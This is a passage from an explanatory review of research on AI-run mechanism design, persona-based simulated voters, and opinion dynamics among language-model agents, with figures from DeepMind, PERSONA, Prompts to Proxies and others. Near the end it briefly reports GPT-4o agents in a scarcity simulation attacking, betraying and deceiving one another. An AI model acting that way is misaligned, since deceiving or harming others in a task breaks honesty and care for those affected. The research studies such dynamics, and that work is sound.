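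Zheng and colleagues argue that their approach avoids the Lucas critique, the objection that past data cannot show how people will behave under a new policy, because people adapt to it. Simulated workers who keep learning do adapt, but only in the ways that their utility formula rewards, and the 2021 paper considers only rational behaviour. Virtual players reproduce irrational habits, but they learned those habits under old mechanisms, and a new one may produce situations that no one in the recordings faced. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that their virtual players had to generalise to such situations, and they addressed this by recording more people under the new mechanism and training again.

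### Sharing a pool that can run dry

A later DeepMind study, *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025), is a better test of whether imitations can cope with new mechanisms. In each round of its game, a planner offers four players "flowers" from a common pool. Each player keeps some and returns the rest, and the returned flowers grow by 40% as they go back into the pool. The pool can hold at most 200 flowers, and once it is empty the game is effectively over.

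If the planner offers the whole pool each round, players can sustain it by returning at least 1/1.4, or about 71%, of what they receive. Starting from a full pool of 200 flowers, they can keep about 57 per round between them. If they kept everything in the first round, they would get 200 in total.

The hand-written mechanisms combine two principles. An equal mechanism gives everyone the same share of the pool, and a proportional one divides it according to what each player returned in the previous round. With R for the pool and w for a weight between 0 and 1, a player's offer is

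w × R/4 + (1 − w) × R × (her last return / total of all last returns).

The preprint *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024) shows a round in which the four players receive 50 flowers each and return 14, 0, 0 and 28. The pool shrinks to 58.8. The equal mechanism (w = 1) would next offer 14.7 to each player, including the two who returned nothing. The proportional mechanism (w = 0) would offer 19.6 to the player who returned 14, 39.2 to the player who returned 28, and nothing to the other two. Those two would then have nothing to return, so they would stay excluded for the rest of the game.

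The researchers trained virtual players on 537 human games and then trained a planner to maximise the total coins these players kept. This is a utilitarian objective, whereas the earlier study maximised votes. In the first experiment, 160 groups of four people played for 40 rounds, with 40 groups under each mechanism.

| Mechanism | Games that lasted all 40 rounds | Games that ended with all four players active |
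|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | 5% |
| Mixed (w = 0.5) | 30% | 30% |
| Proportional | 60% | none |
| Learned planner | 65% | about 36% |

Players kept about 150% more under the learned planner than under the proportional mechanism, the best of the baselines. The amounts they kept were also more equal, with a Gini index slightly above 0.2 against just under 0.4. The Gini index was lower still under the equal and mixed mechanisms, at about 0.1, but mostly because everyone earned little. However, more than a third of the planner's games ended early, and it kept all four players active to the end only slightly more often than the mixed mechanism did.

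The planner made unequal offers when the pool was low and more equal ones when it was full. When players returned little, it excluded them, usually for one to five rounds, and then made them a generous offer. When the researchers gave the planner a pool size that was 90% too low, it behaved much like the proportional mechanism, which confirms that its generosity depended on the size of the pool.

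### Did the virtual players predict the people?

Koster and colleagues attribute the planner's success to virtual players that behaved almost exactly like people. They plotted the total kept, the Gini index, the number of active players and the round in which the pool ran out, and the human games matched the simulated ones under every mechanism. Imitation only partly explains this match. According to the preprint, the researchers selected four of their trained networks partly because groups of them earned a lot under the hand-written mechanisms and little under a random one.

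The more convincing evidence comes from a mechanism that did not yet exist when the virtual players were trained. The researchers wanted a rule simple enough to explain to players, so they let the weight w in the formula depend on the pool:

w = (R/200)^22.

The rule uses an exponent of 22 because that value gave the highest earnings with virtual players. It is almost purely proportional until the pool is nearly full: w is only 0.10 at 180 flowers and reaches 0.5 at about 194. Excluded players get back in once the pool holds enough to give them a useful amount.

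Simulations with the virtual players predicted that this rule would earn about as much as the learned planner, and in a second experiment, with 40 groups per mechanism, it did. Both earned more than the proportional mechanism, and the simple rule produced the most equal earnings of the three. This partly answers the Lucas critique, at least for a new rule built from the same components as the old ones. Other predictions remain untested. Simulated games under the learned planner lasted 271 rounds on average, compared with 105 under the proportional mechanism and 32 under the equal one, but the human games ended by round 40.

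For a third experiment, the researchers retrained the virtual players on 990 games and used them to train a new planner. With 80 groups per mechanism, people earned somewhat more under the new planner than under the simple rule, but their earnings were less equal. They clearly preferred the simple rule, rating it as fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and they were more willing to play under it again. Maximising total earnings therefore did not produce the mechanism players liked best, so total earnings can be a poor measure of what a group wants.

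The explanations that people received may account for part of this preference. The instructions described how the simple rule worked, but the researchers deliberately kept the explanation of the learned planner vague, saying only that it aimed to make all players as much money as possible. Even if the preference came entirely from the explanations, it would still count in favour of rules that people can understand, because a neural network's policy is hard to explain in a few sentences.

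To address the worry that people had too little practice, a fourth experiment had groups play three games in a row, either under the new planner or the proportional mechanism with extra advice on how much they could keep without shrinking the pool. Earnings rose from the first game to the third under the planner and fell under the proportional mechanism. The experiment did not include the simple rule, which had been the planner's closest competitor.

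### Who played and what they could choose

Both DeepMind studies recruited people online in the UK and the US. The voting study recorded no personal information, and the common-pool study collected no demographic data, so we cannot tell from either whether older people, poorer people or women preferred different mechanisms. Koster and colleagues say they do not know whether their results hold for other populations. Their analysis also left out the roughly 10% of games in which someone dropped out, although dropouts are a real problem for a mechanism that depends on cooperation.

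The stakes were small. People in the voting study earned up to £8 for 20 to 30 minutes, and a coin in the common-pool game was worth 0.8 pence. Paying real money is better than asking people to imagine a choice, but a head player who might lose a few coins has much less at stake than a taxpayer deciding whether to move abroad. The researchers assigned endowments at random, and people might judge redistribution differently if the head player had earned the extra coins.

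The researchers chose the two mechanisms on each ballot, and players could not amend them or propose a third. In the supplement to the voting study, Koster and colleagues present this as a safeguard because people keep some control over the process by choosing the rival mechanisms, but that control belongs to the researchers rather than the players. The players learned about each mechanism by experiencing it, without knowing whether a human or an AI system was running it. Koster and colleagues accept that people might have voted differently after a verbal description, or if they had known who or what was running the mechanism.

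It also helped that votes in this game were easy to predict. In a survey after the vote, the strongest predictor of a person's choice was which mechanism she thought would make her better off. The researchers could observe every payout, so they had a good measure of what each player wanted. No such measure exists for a question like how cautious a chatbot should be, so virtual voters would be much harder to train for it.

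A system trained to win votes can also serve a majority at a minority's expense. Under the voting formula, if a mechanism leaves a player two endowments' worth of coins worse off than its rival would, the chance that she votes for it falls from 50% to about 6%. Taking another two endowments from her lowers it only to about 0.4%. Once a player is almost certain to vote against the mechanism, the designer loses almost no expected votes by treating her even worse.

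Koster and colleagues discuss this danger, known as the tyranny of the majority, and argue that it is less acute in their game because the disadvantaged players outnumber the advantaged one, as in real income distributions. This argument depends on the minority being the advantaged group. In the admissions chatbot example, most users were well off, and the students who needed the aid information were the minority.

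The mechanism trained on rational players neglected the head player, who stopped contributing, and the whole group suffered. This failure suggests another kind of protection for minorities, since a majority that needs a minority's cooperation has a reason to treat it well. But every player in this game had coins to contribute, and a minority with nothing the majority needs would not have this leverage.

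The researchers also suggest adding protection for minorities to the training objective, much as laws protect minorities from majority votes. The common-pool preprint shows in simulation that something similar is technically possible. Adding a penalty for inequality to the planner's objective made earnings more equal, but larger penalties reduced total earnings more. Somebody still has to decide how large the penalty should be, and according to the voting study's supplement, the problem has no straightforward solution.

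## Language models playing individual citizens

A virtual player can imitate people only in the kind of game recorded in its training data, but a language model can answer as a retired bus driver in Houston voting on a sales tax, even if nobody has recorded such a vote, because its training text contains so much about how people live, talk and argue. Researchers can therefore simulate preferences over transport policies, chatbot answers and moral questions, for which they have no measure as simple as a player's payout. However, the procedure does not ensure that real bus drivers would give the same answers.

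The researcher chooses a target population and writes or samples personas to represent it. The researcher then asks a language model to rate or rank the options as each persona, and combines the replies with an aggregation rule.

The target population is often vague. *Whose Personae?* (2025), a review of 63 studies that used personas, found that 27 targeted a "general population" and only 22 explicitly discussed representativeness. Some members of a population are also hard to consult. Conitzer and colleagues mention small children and animals, whose interests somebody else may have to represent.

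Personas range from a line of demographic facts to several pages of biography. *DeepPersona* (2025) generates long ones from a branching list of human attributes and reports that the extra detail makes simulated survey answers more accurate. The researcher also chooses the language model, the randomness of its replies, and the wording of the prompt. For example, asking what a persona wants for herself may give a different answer from asking what would be best for her neighbourhood.

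How personas are weighted can decide the outcome of a vote. Suppose 80% of homeowner personas and 30% of renter personas support a proposal. If the researcher writes equal numbers of each, the proposal passes with 55% support. If she weights them to match a real population that is 30% owners, it fails with 45%.

### A reusable population of personas

*PERSONA* (Castricato, Lile and colleagues, 2024) introduces a simulated population of personas for testing AI systems meant to serve people who disagree. A researcher with a new model can question the personas about its answers as often as she likes. Data from real annotators covers only the answers they rated, and she usually can't go back and ask the same people about new ones.

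The personas start from the US Census Bureau's records of individual survey respondents. Ordinary census tables give little information about how attributes combine, so a researcher who drew age and income separately could end up with a sixteen-year-old on a surgeon's salary. GPT-4 screened the profiles and removed about 8.5% as inconsistent. The researchers added personality traits, core values and quirks, and GPT-4 filled in open-ended details such as lifestyle. This produced 1,586 personas. (The paper's conclusion describes 1,000 plus 568, but only 1,586 fits its count of preference pairs.)

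The questions come from PRISM, a dataset of conversations between language models and people from many countries. The researchers used GPT-4 to remove prompts unlikely to divide opinion, which left 3,868 of the original 8,011. For each pairing of a persona with a question, GPT-4 first wrote an answer without seeing the persona, then rewrote it to reflect the persona's values. The resulting dataset records the persona as preferring the rewritten answer. It contains 200 pairs of answers for each persona, or 317,200 in total.

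When GPT-4 judged the pairs as the persona, it chose the rewritten answer 96% of the time. This is weak evidence about people's preferences, because the same model wrote both answers and judged them.

The pairs also don't form a preference profile. Two personas have only about ten questions in common on average, and even on those they compare different rewritten answers. To hold a vote, a researcher would have to ask the personas to judge a shared list of answers. That would be easy, but she couldn't infer the result from the published preferences.

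As a human check, Castricato and colleagues asked 80 people, four for each of 20 personas, to choose between pairs of answers as their assigned persona would. Cohen's kappa for GPT-4's agreement with the majority was mostly between 0.6 and 0.8. Kappa is 0 when two judges agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. If each answer is chosen half the time, this range means agreement on 80% to 90% of the pairs. The paper is less clear about which model did best, since another passage reports higher agreement for Llama 3 70B and Mistral Large than for GPT-4.

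The 80 people were also role-playing. Their choices show that GPT-4 and human readers draw similar conclusions from a written description, but both might rely on the same stereotype of, say, a devout farmer. Testing how accurately GPT-4 simulates such people would require asking devout farmers for their own opinions, as separate studies of personas do.

PERSONA Bench, the benchmark built on this population, tests whether a model can tailor an answer to one persona. A second model, which is given the persona, judges whether the answer still needs revision. Models given no information about the persona passed only about 5% of the time. Models did best when they first summarised the parts of the persona relevant to the question. The effect of step-by-step reasoning is uncertain, because the paper's text reports that it lowered scores while a figure caption reports the opposite.

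High scores on this benchmark come from giving different people different answers, which avoids the need to aggregate preferences. That may be fine for holiday advice, but a developer deciding what a chatbot should refuse to do for everyone still needs an aggregation rule.

### Weighting agents without matching them to people

Wang, Khoo and Wang (2025), in *Prompts to Proxies*, give up the attempt to make each agent resemble a particular person. They look for a small set of agents whose weighted answers add up to the results of a real survey:

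predicted share choosing an answer = sum of the weights of the agents that choose it.

The method first generates a varied pool of agents without using any human answers. It writes profiles from a bank of attributes, such as political ideology and cognitive biases, and a language model suggests more attributes based on the survey questions. It then measures the spread of the agents' answers to each question. On a yes/no question, the spread is 1 if the agents divide evenly, 0.47 if they divide 90 to 10, and 0 if they all agree. The method generates more agents from the kinds of attributes that produce varied answers, and writes new profiles aimed at the questions on which the agents agree most.

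The second stage introduces real survey results. A regression weights the agents so that their combined answers come close to the human percentages, and a penalty on large weights reduces most of the weights to zero. Variety in the pool matters because weighting can't create an answer that no agent gives. If 20% of people are "very worried" and no agent chooses that answer, no set of weights can match that 20%.

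Suppose 60% of a population answers yes to one survey question and 70% answers yes to another. Three weighted agents can reproduce these results exactly if one says yes to both questions (weight 0.3), one says yes only to the first (0.3), and one says yes only to the second (0.4). With a fourth agent that says no to both, weights of 0.6, 0, 0.1 and 0.3 also fit exactly. The share of the population that says yes to both questions is 30% under the first set of weights and 60% under the second.

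Wang and colleagues prove in general that more than one set of agents can fit the same data, and treat this as a reason not to insist on demographic matching. But the result is a serious problem for holding a vote among the agents. In the nine-voter election at the start, a survey of favourites would show four votes for A, two for B and three for C. If A's supporters ranked C second instead of B, the survey results would be the same, but C would win the Borda count instead of B.

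The main test used 14 rounds of the American Trends Panel, a nationally representative US survey by the Pew Research Center. In each round, the researchers fitted the weights on 85% of the questions and predicted the answers to the rest. They compared three pools of up to 300 agents, all weighted by the same regression.

| Source of the agents | Mean squared error | Square root, in percentage points |
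|---|---|---|
| Random profiles from PERSONA | 0.029 | 17 |
| Profiles from a model asked to be diverse | 0.025 | 16 |
| Prompts to Proxies | 0.014 | 12 |

Wang and colleagues' pool did best in every round and cost about 80 cents per survey. The weights seem to matter about as much as the agents. In the round about science, giving all the agents equal weight raised the pool's error from about 9 points to 18, while the other two pools had errors of about 17 and 19 points even with fitted weights.

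The second survey was the World Values Survey, which asks similar questions in many countries. The typical error was about 12 points for the United States and Great Britain and 15 for Hong Kong. After their weights were refitted to Hong Kong's answers, agents written for the United States predicted Hong Kong better overall than agents written for Hong Kong. But the Hong Kong agents more often did better on the questions where the two populations differ most. An average over all questions can therefore hide errors on the questions where a group's views are distinctive.

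The weights apply to new questions in the same survey, and Wang and colleagues don't claim that they work for other surveys. In one harder test, they fitted the weights on questions about general attitudes, religion and ethics, then used them to predict answers about politics and culture. The results were close to those of a language model fine-tuned on data from 46 countries, although the method used less than 3% as much data.

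An agent with a weight of 0.2 doesn't stand for any identifiable fifth of the population, so a researcher can't use the method to find out who would lose from a decision. Wang and colleagues suggest using it instead as a benchmark for methods that rely on detailed personal data. If such a method can't predict a survey better than their agents, the personal data hasn't improved its predictions.

### A simulated transit referendum

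Yan, Dai and Nie (2025), in *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making*, used language models to simulate a collective decision from the proposals to the final count. In one simulation, each agent represented one of Chicago's 77 community areas, and in a second, one of Houston's 88 "super neighborhoods". The agents voted on how to fund the buses. Each proposal combined a sales tax of 0.5%, 1% or 1.5%, a fare of $0.75, $1.25 or $1.75, and a fee of $0, $0.50 or $1 on each car trip, giving 27 possible proposals.

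A conventional transport model predicted travel times and costs under each proposal, and the agents received these predictions. Each agent was prompted to vote for what best served its community, after considering its residents' disposable income, how much money they had left for non-essentials, and how easily they could reach work, shops and healthcare. The agents voted without discussing the proposals.

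Yan and colleagues tested three voting rules with GPT-4o agents playing Chicago residents. Under the first, agents ranked five proposals and instant-runoff voting chose the winner. Under the second, each agent approved exactly five proposals, and under the third, any number. The same proposal won each time. It would keep Chicago's tax rate at 1%, lower the fare to $0.75 and introduce a $0.50 fee for drivers.

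The transport model also calculated the best proposals for travellers under the utilitarian and egalitarian rules. The agents did not see these two benchmarks. The table compares them with the winners of ten instant-runoff votes.

| | Sales tax | Fare | Driver fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago, utilitarian benchmark | 1.5% | $0.75 | $0.50 |
| Chicago, egalitarian benchmark | 1.5% | $0.75 | $1.00 |
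| Chicago, GPT-4o (10 of 10 votes) | 1% | $0.75 | $0.50 |
| Chicago, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (6 of 10) | 0.5% | $0.75 | $0.50 |
| Chicago, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (4 of 10) | 1% | $0.75 | $0.50 |
| Houston, both benchmarks | 1.5% | $0.75 | $1.00 |
| Houston, GPT-4o (10 of 10) | 0.5% | $0.75 | $1.00 |

The agents agreed with the benchmarks on the fare but always wanted a lower tax, which Yan and colleagues describe as a stronger aversion to taxation. The prompt may have contributed, since two of its three considerations were about how much money residents would have left, and the researchers did not test other wordings. But this doesn't explain why the agents chose the highest driver fee ten times out of ten in Houston. Only about 4% of trips there are by public transport, so nearly everyone would pay the fee, and it is hard to imagine real Houstonians choosing it so consistently. Yan and colleagues suggest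 that the difference between the cities may show some sensitivity to local politics, but they call this preliminary.

Agreement among the voting rules means little here, because GPT-4o's agents hardly disagreed. The study measures the spread of votes by their entropy, which would be 2.32 if every agent listed the same five proposals and 4.75 if the votes were spread evenly over all 27. The entropy was 2.74 for GPT-4o's agents and 4.02 for Claude's.

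Agents told to be average Chicagoans chose the same proposal as GPT-4o's community agents in eight of ten votes. The differences between communities were plausible, with agents from poorer areas preferring lower taxes, but some were tiny. According to the study's regression for GPT-4o, the preferred sales tax would be about 0.03 percentage points lower in a community where every household is low-income than in one where none is.

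The two models' choices differed more when the agents had local statistics. Two of GPT-4o's ten winning policies now included a $1 driver fee. Claude's agents chose the 0.5% tax every time, twice with a higher fare of $1.25. GPT-4o's written reasons were almost all positive in tone, while nearly a third of Claude's were neutral or negative. A city that relied on such a simulation could therefore get a different transport policy by switching to another company's model.

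Nobody asked residents of Chicago or Houston how they would vote. The gap between the agents and the benchmark could come from errors in the personas or in the transport model, or from a real difference between what people want and what would give them the most utility. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their agents may not match actual community preferences, and propose comparing them with surveys. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026) argues that researchers should not simulate a population without its participation.

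### Training on simulated collective decisions

A simulated vote can also produce training data for an AI system. Conitzer and colleagues start from a model that predicts how a person with certain characteristics would rate an answer. Unlike a standard reward model, it keeps different people's ratings separate, so the developers can decide openly how to combine them.

Developers would generate the characteristics of a large, representative group and predict how each member would rate several possible answers to a question. They would use a voting rule to pick the winning answer, then train the system to imitate it, without a reward to maximise. After training on enough questions, the system should be able to give similar answers without a vote.

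When a vote picks a single winner, the system trains on the same example whether that answer won by 51 to 49 or unanimously. Conitzer and colleagues therefore also suggest rules that elect several answers. The system could list three typical answers, which would suit a question about politics better than one about the safe dose of a medicine.

Their more radical version skips this training and holds the vote each time somebody asks a question, as Freedman's juries do. This allows a different electorate for each question, but it takes a lot of computation. With 1,000 simulated voters and 20 candidate answers, the system would need 20,000 predicted ratings before it could reply.

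Near-copies, which changed the Borda winner in the nine-voter election, may be common here because several answers from the same language model may differ only in wording. Under plurality voting, near-copies can split the vote. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, a Chinese restaurant beats an Indian one by 52% to 48%, but if its two floors count as separate options, they get 26% each and the Indian restaurant wins. In a chatbot, a popular position could lose in the same way because the model phrased it in two ways. Conitzer and colleagues offer both versions as proposals for research and report no experiments.

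### Consulting simulated people while answering

*For Questions of Ought, AI Could Use Some SAGE Advice* (Milli, Berker and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar process for questions about what someone ought to do or think, but it does not pick a winner. Under simulation-augmented generation, or SAGE, the system chooses a relevant population, which the user may be able to change. It asks simulated members of that population for their opinions in their own words and combines these into a reply. It also tells the user whom it consulted and how representative the reply is. Milli and colleagues think the main danger with such questions is that a system will steer people towards a conclusion instead of helping them reach their own.

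A system can't question thousands of simulated people every time a user wants advice. *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues, 2026) studies how to choose a few of them, perhaps ten out of a thousand, so that they reflect the whole group.

Their standard is a form of proportional representation. Suppose there are n people and room for k answers. A group with at least ℓn/k members has a claim to ℓ of the k places. If all its members value the same unselected answer at t or more, then at least ℓ of the selected answers must each be worth t or more to some member. This last requirement is fairly weak because each answer may satisfy a different member.

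One procedure that meets this standard gives everyone a budget of 1 and sets the price of a place at n/k, where n is the number of people and k the number of places. At first, people approve only answers they value very highly, and the threshold for approval then gradually falls. As soon as an answer's supporters have enough money between them, they buy it a place. With twelve people and three places, each place costs 4. If eight people share one view and four share another, the eight can buy two places and the four can buy one.

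The usual way to pick typical examples from a dataset is k-means clustering, which looks for k centres that lie close to all the data points. This method can fail to represent groups in proportion to their size. In one of Kraiczy and colleagues' examples, three representatives are chosen for six people, four of whom share a view while the other two each hold a view of their own. K-means selects each view once, but the group of four should get two of the three places because it makes up two-thirds of the people.

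Which selection is better depends on what the user wants. The proportional one shows which view is most common, but it omits one of the three views to repeat another. In a second example, the question is whether pension fund managers may consider ethics when they invest. About 80% of the simulated people lean towards yes. There are four places, so a group needs 25% of the people to be guaranteed one, and the opponents fall short. K-means and random selection both failed the test because they included opponents, though a user who wanted to hear the main arguments might have preferred their selections.

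### How large the pool must be

Kraiczy and colleagues also prove that a random sample of simulated people can represent a far larger population. They assume that each person's preferences on a question, and each possible answer, can be described as directions in a shared space. An answer's value to a person is the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 at a right angle. For a population of N, the theorem requires a sample of

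n = ln(2kN/δ) / (2ε²),

where δ is the accepted chance of failure and ε is the extra share of the population that a group needs before the guarantee covers it. The paper's example has 8 billion people, ten places, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.03, and gives a sample of roughly 9,000. The formula actually gives about 16,000 for these values, and 9,000 would be right for ε = 0.04. Either way, the size of the population hardly matters. A country of 330 million people would still need about 14,000.

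The guarantee is much weaker for the population than for the sample, because the angle can grow fourfold. If every member of a large enough group is within 20° of some answer, that answer is worth at least 0.94 to each of them, but the theorem guarantees only that some member is within 80° of a selected answer, which is worth at least 0.17 to that member. It guarantees nothing for groups whose members are 45° or more from any shared answer. These are worst cases, and typical selections could be much better. The theorem also assumes that every simulation gives exactly the answer its person would like best.

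To avoid questioning the whole sample, a small model predicts roughly what each simulated person would say, the selection procedure runs on these predictions, and the language model writes answers only for the people it selects. This adds two kinds of error. If α is the largest angle between anyone's preferences and their simulation's answer, and η is the largest error in the predictions, a guarantee that would have held at an angle β holds only at

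β + 2α + 4η.

With β at 20°, α at 15° and η at 10°, the total is 90°, at which point an answer has no value. Because α and η are maximums over the sample, one badly simulated person can make the bound useless.

Kraiczy and colleagues tested the selection procedure on two groups. The first group simulated 310 Americans who had taken part in an online discussion of the 2024 campus protests. Each simulation received its participant's demographic details, comments and votes on other people's comments. The discussion had only four questions, so the researchers generated 1,000 related ones. The second group simulated users of a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute.

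For each question, the researchers checked whether the selected answers met a version of the proportionality standard based on distances between answers. Their procedure met the standard more often than k-means or random selection did in both groups, for every number of places from three to ten. All three methods met it less often as the number of places grew, perhaps because smaller groups then have a claim to representation and prediction errors affect smaller groups more.

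These scores measure how well the selected answers represent the simulated pool. The researchers did not have the real people's preferences, so they treated each simulation's answer as exactly what the real person wanted, which sets α to zero. If the simulator had given all 310 participants the same opinion, every selection would have passed, including a random one.

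## Language-model agents that deliberate or influence one another

The simulated citizens described so far gave their opinions separately. If agents can read one another's opinions first, their preferences may change before any rule combines them, and the result depends on who talks to whom. In the nine-voter election at the start, A wins a plurality vote with four votes to C's three and B's two. If B's and C's supporters talk first and one group persuades the other, the candidate they agree on beats A by five to four.

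With language models, the result also depends on how easily the model yields to other agents. Two models that play the same personas in the same discussion can reach different conclusions. When a simulated group agrees, a researcher therefore has to find out whether the discussion or the model produced the agreement.

### Following the majority

*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) studies a minimal form of social influence. Each of 50 agents, all running on the same language model, supports one of two opinions, such as "renewable energy" or "fossil fuels". At each step, a randomly chosen agent sees a list of the other 49 agents' opinions and chooses which opinion to support. The agents give no arguments and remember nothing, including their own previous opinion.

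The balance of opinion, m, is the number of agents supporting the first opinion minus the number supporting the second, divided by the size of the group. An even split gives m = 0, and a split of 5 to 45 gives m = −0.8. For almost every model and pair of opinions, the probability that an agent chose the first opinion followed the curve

P(m) = ½ × (1 + tanh[β(m + h)]).

Here β measures the pull of the majority and h measures the model's own bias towards the first opinion. The formula is equivalent to Bradley–Terry with 2β(m + h) as the gap between the two rewards, so an opinion's popularity in the group works like an extra reward for choosing it.

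Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.1. In an evenly divided group of 50, an agent chooses the first opinion about 60% of the time. If 5 agents support it, that share falls to about 6%. With fewer than about 20 supporters at the start, the first opinion tends to lose supporters until about 48 agents hold the other opinion.

De Marzo and colleagues call this collective misalignment. It occurs when a group that would settle on one opinion from an even start settles on the opposite one because its agents follow an initial majority. According to their theory, which they borrow from the physics of magnets, such a state can last only if β is greater than 1 and the size of the bias is below

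√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) × arctanh √(1 − 1/β).

This limit is about 0.27 when β is 2 and about 0.43 when β is 3, so a stronger pull from the majority can overcome a stronger bias.

The researchers ran groups of Gemma 3 27B agents 25 times from each of seven starting splits between two opinions, "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". Groups that started evenly divided consistently settled on gender self-identification. When 15 agents started with that opinion and 35 with the other, some runs settled on each. When the split was 5 to 45, virtually all runs settled on biological sex classification. Groups running on Llama 3.1 8B always returned to gender self-identification. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, Gemma's groups always moved to renewable energy, even when only a very small minority started out favoring it.

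Of 100 pairs of opinions, more than 60% fell in the region where a misaligned majority can last for Gemma, compared with about 60% for a Gemini model and 30% for GPT-5 mini. To check the theory, the researchers took 20 pairs for each of nine models and started groups with 95% of the agents on the side the model disfavoured. The formula correctly separated the pairs where groups stayed on that side from those where they returned to the favoured one.

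Temporarily adding stubborn agents can have the same effect as an uneven start. On the gender question, the researchers added 35 agents that always supported the disfavoured opinion. The original 50 agents switched to that opinion and did not switch back after the researchers removed the stubborn agents. On the energy question, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect. In the example with β = 2 and h = 0.1, about 15 stubborn agents would in theory be enough to turn a group of 50.

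"Misalignment" is a questionable name for this, because here it means a departure from the model's own bias, which may or may not agree with human values. Some of the 100 pairs, such as pizza against pasta, are matters of taste. If a model's bias were harmful, a misaligned group would be an improvement. The result is more important as a warning about counting votes after agents have seen one another's opinions, because a seemingly overwhelming vote of 48 to 2 may show only which side had more agents at the start.

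### What happens as the group grows

Agents can also influence one another without seeing the whole group. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, used the naming game, in which two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five meetings. There are only 1,365 possible memories, so the researchers recorded how likely the model was to pick each word given each memory. This let them simulate very large groups without running the model again.

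In groups of 24, the agents' initial preference poorly predicted the group's choice. With Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o, groups choosing between "American" and "Mexican" favoured "Mexican" more strongly than individual agents did. Individual agents were neutral between "White" and "African", but groups favoured "African". Individual agents leaned towards "straight" over "gay", but groups more often settled on "gay".

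A group can settle on a word that its members initially disfavour, because the initial preference directly affects only each member's first choice. Later choices depend on how the model reacts to matches and mismatches. In an invented example with simpler agents, each agent starts with word X 55% of the time and word Y otherwise, and keeps its word after a match. After a mismatch, the agent that said X switches with probability 0.55 and the one that said Y switches with probability 0.5. Two agents settle on Y 47% of the time, a group of 24 does so 88% of the time, and a group of 100 almost always does. In a small group the first few choices can decide the outcome, but in a larger one the slight difference in switching builds up over many meetings.

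Flint and colleagues found the same pattern with the language models. Groups of Llama agents reversed the preference for "straight" only when they had at least six members. As groups grew, one word became more likely to win, until it won every time the group reached agreement, though a few large Llama groups never agreed. Reaching that point took only two agents when Llama chose between "short" and "tall", but about 10,000 when Qwen chose between "Black" and "White".

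The winning word also depended on the model. Individual agents had nearly identical preferences between "her" and "his" in all four models, yet Qwen and Phi groups settled on "her", while GPT and Llama groups settled on "his". Llama groups nearly always settled on the same word for a given pair, whereas interaction changed the results only mildly in GPT groups. Testing single agents for bias would have missed most of these differences.

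In De Marzo and colleagues' experiments with groups of 20 to 500 agents, the majority's influence stayed level or rose slightly as groups grew, while the model's own bias tended to weaken. Larger groups may therefore be more likely to get stuck with a misaligned majority.

### Changing how many agents hold a value

*Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a community in which agents can starve, whereas the agents described so far had only opinions or words to agree on. The community begins with 25 residents, all running on GPT-4o, who choose among three factories and share each factory's output. Residents can send messages, give resources away or attack one another, and the simulation removes any who cannot cover their daily consumption.

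Limited production makes residents compete. At full efficiency, the factories together produce 25 units a day, about what 25 residents consume. A factory with eight workers reaches only about 65% efficiency, so residents soon have to draw on their reserves. Zhang and colleagues intended the world as a stress test and say that its results do not predict what would happen in a richer or better regulated one.

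The researchers used prompts to strengthen or remove one of ten human values, such as benevolence, tradition or power, in 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of residents. They mainly measured the average population over time as a share of the initial population. This share changed abruptly when about a quarter of residents lacked benevolence, and when about three quarters had a stronger desire for power. A minority's values can therefore have an effect much larger than its share of the population.

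Zhang and colleagues also estimated how many residents the community could lose before it tended to collapse instead of recovering. The margin was 19 residents without prompting about values and only 5.4 when the prompts removed benevolence. Removing tradition raised it slightly, to 21.4. But strengthening tradition made residents more cooperative and their holdings more equal, though the population grew somewhat less. The best level of tradition therefore depends on the measure of success, as the best rule did in the warehouse experiment.

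The exact tipping points are uncertain, because a sudden change cannot be distinguished from a steep slope with only five levels of prevalence, and some measures are averages of only three runs. The prompts may also have changed more than one value at a time. GPT-5 identified behaviours such as betrayal and deception from the agents' logs, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it may share biases with the model it was judging. A check with a Mistral model gave similar patterns, but the thresholds for collapse depend on the model.

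### Separating the society from the model

When agents' opinions converge during a discussion, the agents may have persuaded one another, but their opinions may also have shifted because the researcher kept asking for them. Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026) tested this in *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* by running the same agents with and without discussion.

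In each run, ten agents with one-sentence personas considered whether governments should subsidise electric cars. In each of 20 rounds, every agent wrote a statement, read the others' statements from the previous round, and rated six claims from 1 to 7. The ratings gave each agent a position from −1 (against subsidies) to 1 (in favour). Agents in the control runs rated the same claims but did not write or read statements.

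One set of personas had opinions but no strong commitment, and its positions had a standard deviation of 0.47 at the start. The other set consisted of five firm supporters and five firm opponents. The table gives the standard deviation at the end, so higher numbers mean more disagreement. (Four of the control figures in the first column are calculated from differences that the paper reports.)

| Model | Uncommitted, no discussion | Uncommitted, discussion | Committed, no discussion | Committed, discussion |
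|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.39 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.16 | 0.08 | not tested | not tested |

The uncommitted agents converged at least as much in the control, where they had nobody to talk to, as they did during the discussion, so their convergence is not evidence of persuasion. Claude Opus 5's agents went from 0.47 to 0.16 during the discussion and converged just as much without it. Claude Sonnet 5's agents converged less with the discussion than without it.

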